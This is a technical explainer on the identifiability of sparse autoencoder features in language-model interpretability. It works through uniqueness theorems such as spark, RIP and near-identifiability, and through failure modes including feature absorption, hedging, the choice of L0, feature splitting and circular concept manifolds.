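The first sum is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ and the second is 0.25, so the true standard deviation is about 0.50. A Gaussian centred on the first explanation has a standard deviation of 0.05, a tenth of the true value. Variational training tends to produce this error because its divergence heavily penalises placing probability where the true posterior has almost none. A single Gaussian wide enough to cover both peaks would put much of its probability between them, so training fits one peak instead. Better data of the same kind would only narrow the interval around whichever peak training happened to fit, as with the café accountant's receipts.

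Some extra peaks only renumber the latents, but others are different solutions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that, for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs equally accurately but activates different atoms on a non-negligible share of inputs. Both encoders use the same dictionary, so even perfect agreement about the atoms would leave the codes uncertain. When the dictionary is also unknown, there can be more solutions that fit equally well. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) lists as one of the field's lessons that good estimation performance does not guarantee valid uncertainty estimates.

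Inclusion probabilities for individual latents omit how the latents depend on each other. For the two similar atoms, the probabilities are 0.78 and 0.22. Treating the atoms as independent would give a 17% chance that both are present and a 17% chance that neither is, although by assumption exactly one is present. A faithful summary therefore has to list whole codes with their probabilities. A researcher can find the alternative codes by restarting the fit from different points or by searching directly for other codes that reconstruct the activation equally well. Drawing more samples from a posterior centred on one code will not reveal them.

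## Checking whether activations can determine the features

Restarting a fit can turn up alternative solutions, but it can't prove that there are no others. That requires a theorem showing that, with unlimited activations from a certain model, exactly one dictionary and one set of codes fit them, apart from order, sign and scale. The solution is not unique in this sense for Gaussian factors. It is unique for sparse factors under certain conditions, but SAEs trained on language models meet only some of them.

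### Gaussian factors and rotation

Suppose $x = Dz$, where the factors in $z$ are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and let $Q$ be any rotation. Then

$$Dz = (DQ)(Q^\top z),$$

$$Q^\top z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ Q^\top Q) = \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

As in factor analysis, no amount of data can distinguish $DQ$ from $D$. If the original factors were "French" and "medical", rotating them by 45 degrees gives "French plus medical" and "French minus medical", which fit the data just as well.

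Independent factors can be distinguished from their rotations if they are not Gaussian. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with a Gaussian's, and is zero for a Gaussian. If two independent factors have variance 1 and excess kurtosis $\kappa$, the mixture $z_1\cos\theta + z_2\sin\theta$ has excess kurtosis $\kappa(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)$. For Laplace factors, $\kappa = 3$, so the mixture's excess kurtosis is 3 along either true axis and 1.5 halfway between them. A researcher can therefore find the axes by varying $\theta$ until the excess kurtosis peaks. This doesn't work for Gaussian factors, because the excess kurtosis is zero at every angle.

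Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that independence determines the factors up to order and scale if there are as many factors as dimensions, the mixing is invertible, there is no noise, and at most one factor is Gaussian. Superposition violates the requirement that there be as many factors as dimensions, so theorems about dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions mostly rely on sparsity instead.

### Unique codes for a known dictionary

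Even when someone hands us the correct dictionary, an activation may have several sparse codes. Take the atoms $D_1 = (1,0)$, $D_2 = (0,1)$ and $D_3 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, and the activation $(2,1)$. Any two of the atoms reconstruct it exactly:

| Atoms used | Coefficients | L1 cost (sum of absolute values) |
|---|---|---|
| $D_1$ and $D_2$ | $2,\ 1$ | 3 |
| $D_1$ and $D_3$ | $1,\ \sqrt2$ | 2.41 |
| $D_2$ and $D_3$ | $-1,\ 2\sqrt2$ | 3.83 |

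A ReLU SAE can't use the code with a negative coefficient, which leaves two codes. For any activation $(a,b)$ with $a > b > 0$, minimising the L1 norm selects the code that uses $D_1$ and the composite atom $D_3$, because its L1 norm is only $a + 0.41b$, compared with $a+b$ for the code that uses $D_1$ and $D_2$. The activation itself contains no evidence about whether $D_3$ is a real third feature. If it is, the selected code may be right, but if the network represents only $D_1$ and $D_2$, this code is wrong every time both are present.

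The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. Donoho and Elad showed in 2003 how it settles uniqueness. Suppose two codes $z$ and $z'$, each with at most $k$ nonzero coefficients, give the same activation. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. If $z \neq z'$, some set of at most $2k$ atoms is linearly dependent. So whenever

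$$\mathrm{spark}(D) > 2k,$$

each activation has at most one $k$-sparse code. In the example, any two atoms are independent and all three are dependent, so the spark is 3 and the theorem covers only codes with a single atom.

The spark can be much higher in high dimensions. In $d$ dimensions it can be as high as $d+1$, and atoms drawn at random reach that value. For the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, this would guarantee unique codes with up to 384 active atoms. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that practitioners use substitutes for the spark because computing it for a given dictionary is NP-hard. The spark also doesn't account for noise. Two atoms a hundredth of a degree apart are linearly independent, so the spark treats them the same as two perpendicular atoms, even though a tiny error would swap them.

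Mutual coherence is easy to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms:

$$\mu = \max_{i\neq j} \frac{|D_i^\top D_j|}{\lVert D_i\rVert\,\lVert D_j\rVert}.$$

Since the spark is at least $1 + 1/\mu$, codes are unique whenever $k < \tfrac12(1 + 1/\mu)$. But coherence can't be made arbitrarily small once there are more atoms than dimensions. The survey *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* gives the Welch bound, which for $m$ atoms in $d$ dimensions is

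$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}.$$

With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, a common size for a small SAE, the bound is 0.033. Even a perfect arrangement of atoms would then guarantee uniqueness for at most 15 active atoms. With random atoms, the closest of the 8.4 million pairs would have a cosine of about 0.19, which guarantees uniqueness for only two or three active atoms. An SAE with 40 active latents therefore fails this test regardless of training. We learn little from this failure because the test depends only on the closest pair of atoms in the dictionary.

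The restricted isometry property (RIP) looks at groups of atoms instead of pairs. A dictionary has it at level $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every code $z$ of the stated sparsity. In other words, small groups of atoms are nearly orthogonal. If this holds for $2k$-sparse codes with $\delta < 1$, two $k$-sparse codes for the same activation must be equal. It also limits the damage from noise: if both codes reconstruct the activation to within $\epsilon$, they differ by at most $2\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta}$. For the three atoms in the example, $\delta$ is exactly 1, because the code $(1, 1, -\sqrt2)$ produces the zero vector, and the bound becomes infinite.

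A stronger condition covers codes found by minimising an L1 objective. *An Online Dictionary Learning-Based Compressive Data Gathering Algorithm in Wireless Sensor Networks* quotes a theorem that the error in these codes stays within a bound that depends on the noise if $\delta$ for $2k$-sparse codes is below one half. Verifying either condition directly would require examining every set of $2k$ atoms, and with 4,096 atoms and $k = 40$ there are about $10^{170}$ such sets.

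### Learning the dictionary too

SAE training has to find the dictionary as well as the codes. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the same spark condition is still enough to determine both, given sufficient data. Suppose the activations are exactly $x_i = Da_i$, where the codes $a_i$ are $k$-sparse and $\mathrm{spark}(D) > 2k$. Then, for a suitable set of codes, any other dictionary of the same size that reconstructs every activation exactly with $k$-sparse codes must have the same atoms and codes, up to order and scale. The other dictionary doesn't have to satisfy the spark condition.

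The proof compares the subspaces spanned by groups of atoms in the two dictionaries. All activations that use the same $k$ atoms of the first dictionary lie in one $k$-dimensional subspace. With enough of these activations, at least $k$ linearly independent ones must also share a support (the set of atoms with nonzero coefficients) in the second dictionary, because the number of possible supports is finite. The two groups of atoms then span the same subspace. Once every such subspace has been matched, the atoms must match too, since the subspaces containing an atom intersect in the line it spans.

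The theorem's weak point is the amount of data it assumes. For a given dictionary, $k+1$ random activations from each possible support are enough. That is 135 activations with ten atoms and two active at a time, and about $10^{98}$ with 4,096 atoms and 40 active. These counts are sufficient rather than necessary, so they don't show that SAEs need that many tokens, but the theorem offers no guarantee for the data SAEs have. It also assumes exact reconstruction and that every combination of atoms occurs.

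In one of their illustrations, image patches pass through a random projection that halves the number of dimensions, and the atoms learned from the compressed patches look like noise. The codes are still informative, because correlating them with the original images recovers the familiar edge-like atoms of natural images. So an atom that looks meaningless by itself may still have a good code.

### Near-identifiability

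Real SAEs never reconstruct exactly, so a useful theorem has to tolerate error. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* takes two $k$-sparse SAEs with encoders $f, f'$ and dictionaries $D, D'$, trained independently on unlimited data from the same distribution. The model is nearly identifiable if there are tolerances $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_D$ such that

$$\lVert f(x) - \Pi f'(x)\rVert \le \epsilon_z \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert D - D'\Pi^\top\rVert \le \epsilon_D$$

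for almost every activation, where $\Pi$ reorders the latents and may flip their signs. This is a form of statistical identifiability. If the codes are bounded, some pair of tolerances always exists, so the definition has no force until someone shows that they are small.

The impossibility theorem covers the codes separately because encoders that share a dictionary can still disagree, and its proof constructs a dictionary on which they can. In the smallest case, with $k=2$ active atoms, the dictionary contains $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and two atoms between them, such as $(0.894, 0.447)$ and $(0.447, 0.894)$. Either pair spans the plane, so both can represent the same activations. The activation $(1,1)$ has the code $1, 1$ in the outer pair and $0.745, 0.745$ in the inner pair, and an encoder can switch between these codes without changing any reconstruction. For larger $k$, the construction adds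 $k-2$ atoms that both codes share.

This is limited evidence about trained SAEs, because the construction puts every atom in the same $k$-dimensional space, while a dictionary for language-model activations has to span hundreds of dimensions. The swap would also work wherever a real dictionary contained two pairs of atoms in a common plane, but the theorem doesn't establish how often that happens.

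The positive result replaces RIP with a condition that concerns only combinations of atoms the SAE actually uses. Take the supports $S_1$ and $S_2$ of two independent activations and let $S = S_1 \cup S_2$. The dictionary has the approximate restricted isometry property at level $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert D_S z\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every vector $z$ of coefficients on the atoms in $S$, and for almost every such pair. Two nearly parallel atoms no longer matter if no pair of inputs ever brings them together. The price is that the conclusion holds only for the distribution of inputs in question, so it may fail on a different kind of text.

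The theorem needs four more assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | What a researcher can check |
|---|---|---|
| Richness | For every atom, two observed supports that have only that atom in common | Directly: one such pair per atom is enough |
| Diversity | Among activations with the same support, coefficients that vary in all $k$ directions | Very little, because most exact supports are rare |
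| Small error | Reconstruction error below a limit on almost every activation | The error, but not the limit, which depends on diversity |
| Bounded data | A maximum length $B$ for the activations | Directly; normalising the activations ensures it |

The argument follows the same route as that of Hillar and Sommer, with an error bound at each step. Diversity supplies $k$ well-spread activations that share a support in both SAEs. Because both reconstructions are close to the activations, the two patches are nearly parallel. Richness then supplies two patches that cross in a single atom, and the approximate isometry condition keeps them from crossing at so shallow an angle that a small error would move the crossing a long way. Their partners in the second SAE must also share exactly one atom, and the two atoms nearly coincide:

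$$\lVert D_j - s_j D'_{\pi(j)}\rVert \le 2C\eta, \qquad \eta = \frac{2\sqrt{k}\,\epsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}.$$

Here $\pi$ matches the atoms, $s_j$ is a sign, $\epsilon$ is the largest reconstruction error and $\zeta$ measures the diversity of the codes. The constant $C$ equals 3 when $\delta = 0$ and grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches 1. For the codes, the corresponding bound is

$$\lVert z - \Pi z'\rVert \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}} + \frac{2\sqrt{k}\,C\eta\,(B+\epsilon)}{1-\delta}.$$

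The second term accounts for the mismatch between the two SAEs' atoms, so only the first term remains if their dictionaries are the same. Both bounds approach zero as the reconstruction error approaches zero, if everything else stays fixed.

The published proof had a gap. After the paper's acceptance, the researchers translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and found that their diversity assumption was too weak. It required one well-spread batch of activations with a given support in the first SAE, but those activations might have had different supports in the second. The revised assumption requires the codes on each support to fill some region of positive volume, so that there is still a well-spread batch among activations that share a support in both SAEs. Lean has verified the final bounds, but the step that derives the batch from the revised assumption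 has only a written proof.

### Which assumptions hold for language models

The isometry condition is the paper's most practical contribution, because a researcher can compute it for any pair of inputs. Let $G = D_S^\top D_S$ be the matrix of inner products between the atoms in $S$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The condition requires all of them to lie between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports an average instead,

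$$\mathcal{R}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_i (\lambda_i - 1)^2,$$

computed on the $2k$ latents with the largest encoder outputs for each input. A standard TopK SAE on Pythia-160M with $k=40$ has an average $\mathcal{R}$ of 0.183, and a version trained to reduce the quantity has 0.114. For comparison, 80 atoms drawn at random in 768 dimensions would give about $79/768 = 0.103$.

These averages can't show that $\delta$ is below 1. The guarantee disappears when an eigenvalue reaches zero, which means that the atoms in $S$ are linearly dependent, but one zero among 80 eigenvalues adds only $1/80 = 0.0125$ to $\mathcal{R}$. Both SAEs could therefore contain dependent sets. The average does give a lower limit on $\delta$ for the standard SAE, because some of the sets used must have an eigenvalue at least $\sqrt{0.183} \approx 0.43$ away from 1. It would be more informative to report the smallest eigenvalue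 over many pairs of inputs, since finding the eigenvalues of an 80 by 80 matrix takes almost no time. This could reveal a violation, but wouldn't rule one out among the pairs that weren't sampled.

The richness assumption is also easy to test and easy to violate. If one latent fires on every token, any two supports share it, so no other atom can be the only one they share. The assumption also fails if an atom appears only when a particular other atom does, or if a latent never fires.

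The diversity assumption is more doubtful. Taken literally, it is false, because a language model with a finite vocabulary and context can produce only a finite number of activations at a given layer, so their codes can't fill any volume. There may still be enough activations to behave like a continuous cloud. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* argues along these lines that the assumption would fail only in pathological cases, such as a $k$-sparse code for data with fewer than $k$ degrees of freedom. But that case may be common, because a TopK SAE with $k = 40$ uses 40 coefficients even where the activations vary in only ten directions.

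The limit on reconstruction error is the assumption that real SAEs most clearly violate. The proof requires

$$\epsilon \le \frac{\zeta(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha+2)}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}.$$

If the dictionary were ideal, with $\delta = 0$ and therefore $\alpha = 1$, the limit on the error for $k = 40$ would be $\zeta/152$. For activations of length 1, $\zeta$ can't be much above 1, so the error would have to stay below about 0.7% of an activation's length on practically every input. The standard SAE on Pythia-160M has a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length 1, so its typical error is about 41% of the length, roughly sixty times the limit.

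The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about that SAE. For now, it is useful for identifying what to improve: the reconstruction, the conditioning of atoms that occur together, and the variety of contexts in which each atom appears. Experiments are needed to test whether improving these makes real SAEs more stable.

### Partial recovery of true features

Two SAEs can learn nearly the same features and both be wrong, so we also need to know when an SAE recovers the features that generated the data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a simplified SAE that has no bias or sparsity penalty and uses the transpose of the decoder as its encoder. The paper assumes that the true features are independent and that each is absent with probability $S$.

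Reconstruction and recovery are different targets. Suppose the SAE has learned the correct atoms, and let $e$ be the difference between the true code and the one it returns. The squared error of the code is $\lVert e\rVert^2$, but training measures

$$\lVert De\rVert^2 = e^\top D^\top D\, e.$$

An error $e$ in the feature strengths does not change the reconstruction if $De = 0$. In an example from Cui and colleagues, the atoms are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and the features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the activation is $(0.5, 0.2)$. The SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect, but the second feature, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third is missing. They call this feature shrinking.

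In their second example, the atoms point in three directions 120 degrees apart, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0, so it misses two of the three features.

They present both cases as failures of SAEs, but some of the information is lost before the activation reaches the SAE. When two features point in opposite directions, the activation contains only the difference between their strengths, so no method could recover 1.0 and 0.8 from 0.2. In the second example, the three atoms sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from each strength leaves the activation unchanged. A solver that looked for the sparsest exact code would find 0.4, 0.2 and 0. These strengths are wrong, but they keep the two stronger features in the right order. The SAE does worse because its encoder is simple, which is an instance of the amortisation gap.

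Both examples assume that training finds the true atoms. Cui and colleagues state a theorem that the true atoms minimise the loss whenever features that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. But in their proof they look only for a point where the slope of the loss is zero, and in the example with three atoms at 120 degrees, the slope isn't zero at the true atoms. If two features are present with strength 1, the SAE with the true atoms returns half the activation. Scaling up all its weights slightly reduces this error in proportion to the change, while the error added to activations with a single feature grows only with the square of the change. So if features ever occur together, the true atoms can't be the exact optimum for this SAE. Atoms with the right directions but the wrong lengths might still be optimal, which would matter more for measuring features' strength than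 for naming them.

Their result for very sparse features is better supported. As $S$ approaches 1, nearly every non-zero activation contains only one feature. If no two atoms have a positive inner product, a ReLU SAE with the true atoms then activates exactly one latent at the correct strength, and its loss is zero. They also claim that this solution is unique when the SAE has as many latents as there are features, but in the proof they work through only the case of two perpendicular atoms and then assert the general case.

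Whether sparsity is extreme depends on the number of features as well as on $S$. With 200 features that are each absent 99% of the time, about 60% of activations still contain two or more. The theorem needs the average number of features per activation to be well below one, while the SAEs on Pythia-160M use 40 latents for every token. The condition on inner products is also restrictive, because at most $2d$ atoms can satisfy it in $d$ dimensions, or 1,536 atoms in 768 dimensions. Cui and colleagues note that TopK and JumpReLU can tolerate some positive inner products. For instance, if all atoms have length 1 and an activation contains one feature, the correct atom always has the largest inner product with that activation, so TopK with $k = 1$ selects it.

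Their synthetic test packs 200 features into 20 dimensions, so the ReLU theorem doesn't cover it. Even so, each latent responded to fewer true features as sparsity increased, as expected. As a remedy, they propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that mix many features. On Pythia-160M, this raised a score for how well descriptions predict a latent's activity by an average of 3.8 percentage points over twelve layers. No one knows that model's true features, so the score can't show whether the SAE recovered more of them.

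Other theorems require less extreme sparsity or do not assume true features at all. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Tang and colleagues that only recovering the true features minimises an approximate loss, which is valid when features are sparse enough. The paper itself derives constraints that any optimal dictionary must satisfy, without assuming that sparse features generated the data. Researchers can use these constraints to study what an SAE's atoms reveal about activations that the sparse model describes badly.

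## Ambiguities caused by related and multidimensional concepts

The uniqueness theorems for sparse codes assume that features occur in enough different combinations, but many concepts don't. The word "short" always starts with S, French text often mentions Paris, and late Monday evening is close to early Tuesday morning. When activations have this kind of structure, an SAE can reach its lowest loss with latents that don't match the concepts, and more data of the same kind won't fix the mismatch.

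### Specific latents that absorb a general concept

Suppose a network represents "starts with S" by a unit direction $u_1$ and the word "short" by a unit direction $u_2$ at right angles to it. The activations then contain $u_1$ alone or $u_1 + u_2$, but never $u_2$ alone. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed that a whole family of SAEs reconstructs such activations perfectly. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, take the encoder weights and atoms

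$$w_1 = u_1 - \delta u_2, \quad w_2 = u_2, \qquad D_1 = u_1, \quad D_2 = u_2 + \delta u_1.$$

For the activation $u_1$, the code is $(1, 0)$ whatever $\delta$ is. For $u_1 + u_2$, the code is $(1-\delta,\ 1)$, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)u_1 + (u_2 + \delta u_1) = u_1 + u_2.$$

At $\delta = 0$, each latent tracks one concept. At $\delta = 1$, feature absorption occurs, meaning that the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short" and the atom for "short" contains both directions.

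Since every $\delta$ gives a perfect reconstruction, the sparsity penalty determines $\delta$. Let $p_{11}$ be the share of activations with both concepts and $p_{10}$ the share with only the general one. The expected sum of the coefficients is $p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$, which is lowest at $\delta = 1$. This sum ignores the length of the atoms, and $D_2$ gets longer as $\delta$ grows. If each coefficient is weighted by the length of its atom, the penalty for an activation with both concepts is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of their $k$ places for another latent.

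Repeated training runs could therefore all give $\delta = 1$, a stable but wrong result. The general latent's atom points in exactly the right direction, but the code is incorrect.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma-2 models. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its atom has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear classifier's "starts with S" direction, but it fires strongly enough to contribute about as much of that direction as latent 6510 normally does. Zeroing latent 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the classifier's direction from the atom, so the spelling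 information for this word passes through latent 1085.

Their absorption rate measures how common this is. It counts the words that meet three conditions:

- a linear classifier identifies the first letter correctly;
- all the main latents for that letter are silent;
- one other latent, with an atom that points at least slightly in the classifier's direction, has by far the largest causal effect.

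The absorption rate is the number of absorption cases divided by the number of words the classifier gets right. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and the rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still fires weakly. Varying the strength of the general feature produced this weak firing in their synthetic tests. When both features had strength 1, the general latent's coefficient was 0.22 instead of 1.

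Someone who wants to know whether a general concept is present should therefore use as the estimand a group of latents made up of the general latent and the specific latents that have absorbed its direction. A single latent that is active whenever the concept is present would require a different model.

### Correlated concepts in a small dictionary

Absorption can happen even when the dictionary has enough latents for every feature. When it has too few, the reconstruction error causes a different problem, in which a latent for one feature picks up part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*.

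A small regression shows how. Suppose there are two features with perpendicular unit directions, each present at strength 1 or absent, and the SAE has a single latent that fires at strength 1 exactly when feature 1 is present. The atom and bias that minimise the squared error are

$$D = u_1 + \big[P(2 \mid 1) - P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)\big]\,u_2, \qquad c = P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)\,u_2,$$

where $P(2 \mid 1)$ is the probability that feature 2 is present when feature 1 is. The bracket is zero only if the features are independent. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. These predictions match the experiments that Chanin and colleagues ran with single-latent SAEs:

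| Relation between the features | $P(2\mid1)$ | $P(2\mid\text{not }1)$ | Predicted share of $u_2$ | What training produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | A clean latent, with $u_2$ in the bias at strength 0.2 |
| Feature 2 requires feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | A positive share, about a quarter |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | A positive share, which a strong L1 penalty removed |
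| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A negative share, which a stronger penalty did not remove |

In the second row, the measured share is slightly above the prediction because training can also tilt the encoder towards $u_2$. If the encoder and the atom must point in the same direction, the best share rises to 0.24.

$D$ is also the difference between the mean activation with feature 1 and the mean without it, which is the simple way to compute a CAV. Labels therefore don't prevent this mixing unless the examples with and without feature 1 are balanced for the correlated concept.

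Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They took a trained SAE with $L$ latents, added 64 new ones and continued training. They also continued training a copy without the additions. If the old atoms had contained parts of the features that the new latents now track, those parts should move out of them. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the extended and unextended versions of old atom $i$. The hedging degree is

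$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\Delta_i\rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\Delta_i\rVert\Big),$$

where $P_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the space spanned by the new atoms and $P_{\text{rand}}$ onto the space spanned by 64 random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, the hedging degree fell steeply as the dictionary grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it never reached zero.

The random baseline is easy to exceed because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new atoms and the changes in old atoms are likely to favour those directions. A small positive value in a large dictionary is therefore weak evidence of hedging. The steep fall with dictionary size is stronger evidence, as is a case in which the researchers added a single latent. The new latent tracked CSS scripts in web pages, and the old latent that lost most of the new direction tracked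 "rel", an HTML attribute used to link such scripts.

Enlarging the dictionary to reduce hedging can replace it with absorption, because the absorption rate rises with dictionary size.

### Matryoshka SAEs and their trade-off

Matryoshka SAEs, introduced in 2025, are the best-known attempt to prevent absorption by changing the model. They order the latents and require nested groups, such as the first 128 or the first 512, to reconstruct the activation on their own. In a version by Chanin and colleagues, each group of size $m$ has a weight $\beta_m$:

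$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \beta_m\left(\lVert x - \hat{x}_m\rVert_2^2 + \lambda S_m\right).$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty. The standard Matryoshka SAE sets every weight to 1. Suppose the smallest group contains the general latent for "starts with S" but not the latent for "short". If the general latent did not activate on "short", that group would reconstruct the word badly, so training keeps the latent active.

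However, the smallest group is itself a very small SAE, so its latents are prone to hedging. When features are related, hedging adds part of the specific feature's direction to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts part of it. Adjusting the weights on the groups can make these errors cancel. In a synthetic test with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the smallest group gave nearly perfect latents.

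On Gemma-2-2B, with five groups of 128 to 32,768 latents, the best results on several benchmarks came from multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step inward, which gives the smallest group a weight of 0.32. These SAEs beat both standard Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs at sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can classify a concept. But the best weights differed between two benchmarks intended to measure much the same thing, how selectively a concept can be removed, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also showed that a single weight can't always balance every pair of related features. Balancing can therefore reduce the average error, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular latent is clean.

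### Too few or too many active latents

Even with one atom per feature, an SAE can learn the wrong dictionary if it uses the wrong number of latents per activation. Researchers usually treat L0, the average number of active latents, as a free choice that trades sparsity against reconstruction quality. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, which is the average number of features present in an activation.

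If L0 is too low, some of the features present get no active latent. The latents that do fire can then reduce the reconstruction error by including parts of correlated features, as in hedging. In one experiment with five features, an average of two were present at a time. The researchers started an SAE at the true solution and set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and four latents acquired a component of the one feature they were correlated with, positive for positive correlations and negative for negative ones.

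A larger experiment had 50 features, with 11 present on average. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true atoms and the same L0. Comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity, a standard way to rank SAEs, would therefore favour the wrong dictionary. The paper also proves that the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error when L0 is too low.

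Setting L0 too high did less damage than setting it too low. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, while at 5 every latent contained a mixture of features. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training recovered the features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 remained partly wrong.

To find a good L0 without knowing the features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms,

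$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(D_i, D_j)\right|,$$

for a dictionary of $m$ atoms. Mixing makes atoms share components and so raises this average. In the experiment with 50 features, the average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B, the value of L0 chosen by their decoder-based method coincided with the best sparse probing performance, and they conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

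This evidence supports trying several values of L0 more strongly than it supports a single correct value for a language model. The features in the main synthetic tests were perpendicular, so any overlap between atoms was an error, but related concepts in a real network may have directions that overlap. *A is for Absorption* found that the best L0 for detecting first letters was about 25–50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50–100 in the second half, with further differences between letters. An L0 that suits a layer on average may be wrong for a particular concept. The practical response is to fit several models, preferably starting each with a high L0, and check whether the claim holds across them.

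### Dictionary size and feature splitting

Larger dictionaries often replace one general latent with several narrower ones, a phenomenon called feature splitting. In one Gemma Scope SAE, one latent responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens that start with an uppercase "L". To detect such splits, Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on the best $k$ latents for a concept and then on the best $k+1$. If the F1 score rises by more than 0.03, they count the extra latent as part of a split. Real splits typically raised the score by 0.05 to 0.1.

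Unlike absorption, a clean split leaves no unexplained exceptions, because the narrower latents together cover the original concept. But it is unclear which level of detail the network itself uses. A canonical dictionary would have to be complete, with no features missing, and atomic, with no latent that divides into simpler ones. Leask (2025) tested both properties in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

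The test of completeness, called SAE stitching, inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some can replace latents in the smaller SAE that behave similarly. Others improve the smaller SAE's performance when added, so they must capture information that it lacked. The smaller SAE is therefore incomplete, and the larger one may be too, since a still larger SAE might reveal more gaps.

To test atomicity, Leask trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the atoms of the first instead of on activations. Many atoms were combinations of simpler directions that resembled latents from a smaller SAE. In earlier work on meta-SAEs, a latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

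Absorption predicts some of this. If the atoms for "short", "snake" and "silver" have all absorbed the direction for "starts with S", they share a component that a meta-SAE can extract. But being able to decompose a vector doesn't show that the network uses its parts separately. The network may treat "Einstein" as one unit even though its direction is close to a sum of other directions. Like the first SAE, a meta-SAE assumes sparse parts.

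For splitting, accepting several answers is reasonable. Leask recommends either looking for canonical units with other methods or choosing an SAE size that suits the task. A coarse latent for "starts with L" is convenient for studying spelling, while the two narrower latents are better for studying capital letters. But a count of a network's features is meaningful only when given with the size of the dictionary that produced it.

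### Concepts arranged in a circle

Some concepts don't correspond to a single direction at any level of detail. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues recorded activations from Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that gave a time and a day of the week. The activations formed a loop, with Sunday next to Monday. Activations for years formed a helix, and those for colours formed a curved surface. The researchers call these shapes manifolds, meaning curved sets with only a few dimensions. Moving an activation along such a shape changed the model's predictions smoothly, which is some evidence that the network uses the shape.

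To see why a circle is a problem for an SAE, put $m$ unit atoms at equal spacing around a circle of radius 1 in their plane. With three or more atoms, the two neighbours of any point reconstruct it exactly with non-negative coefficients. The average sum of those coefficients around the circle is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/m)}{\pi/m},$$

which is 1.65 for three atoms, 1.07 for seven, and approaches 1 as $m$ grows. The sparsity penalty therefore favours covering the circle with many narrow atoms, as long as the dictionary has room. If the activations are spread evenly, turning all the atoms by the same angle changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. There are then infinitely many optimal dictionaries, and chance determines which one a training run finds. One run might put an atom at noon on Monday and another at midnight. If the activations instead cluster tightly around the seven days, atoms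 centred on the days fit better and the ambiguity largely disappears.

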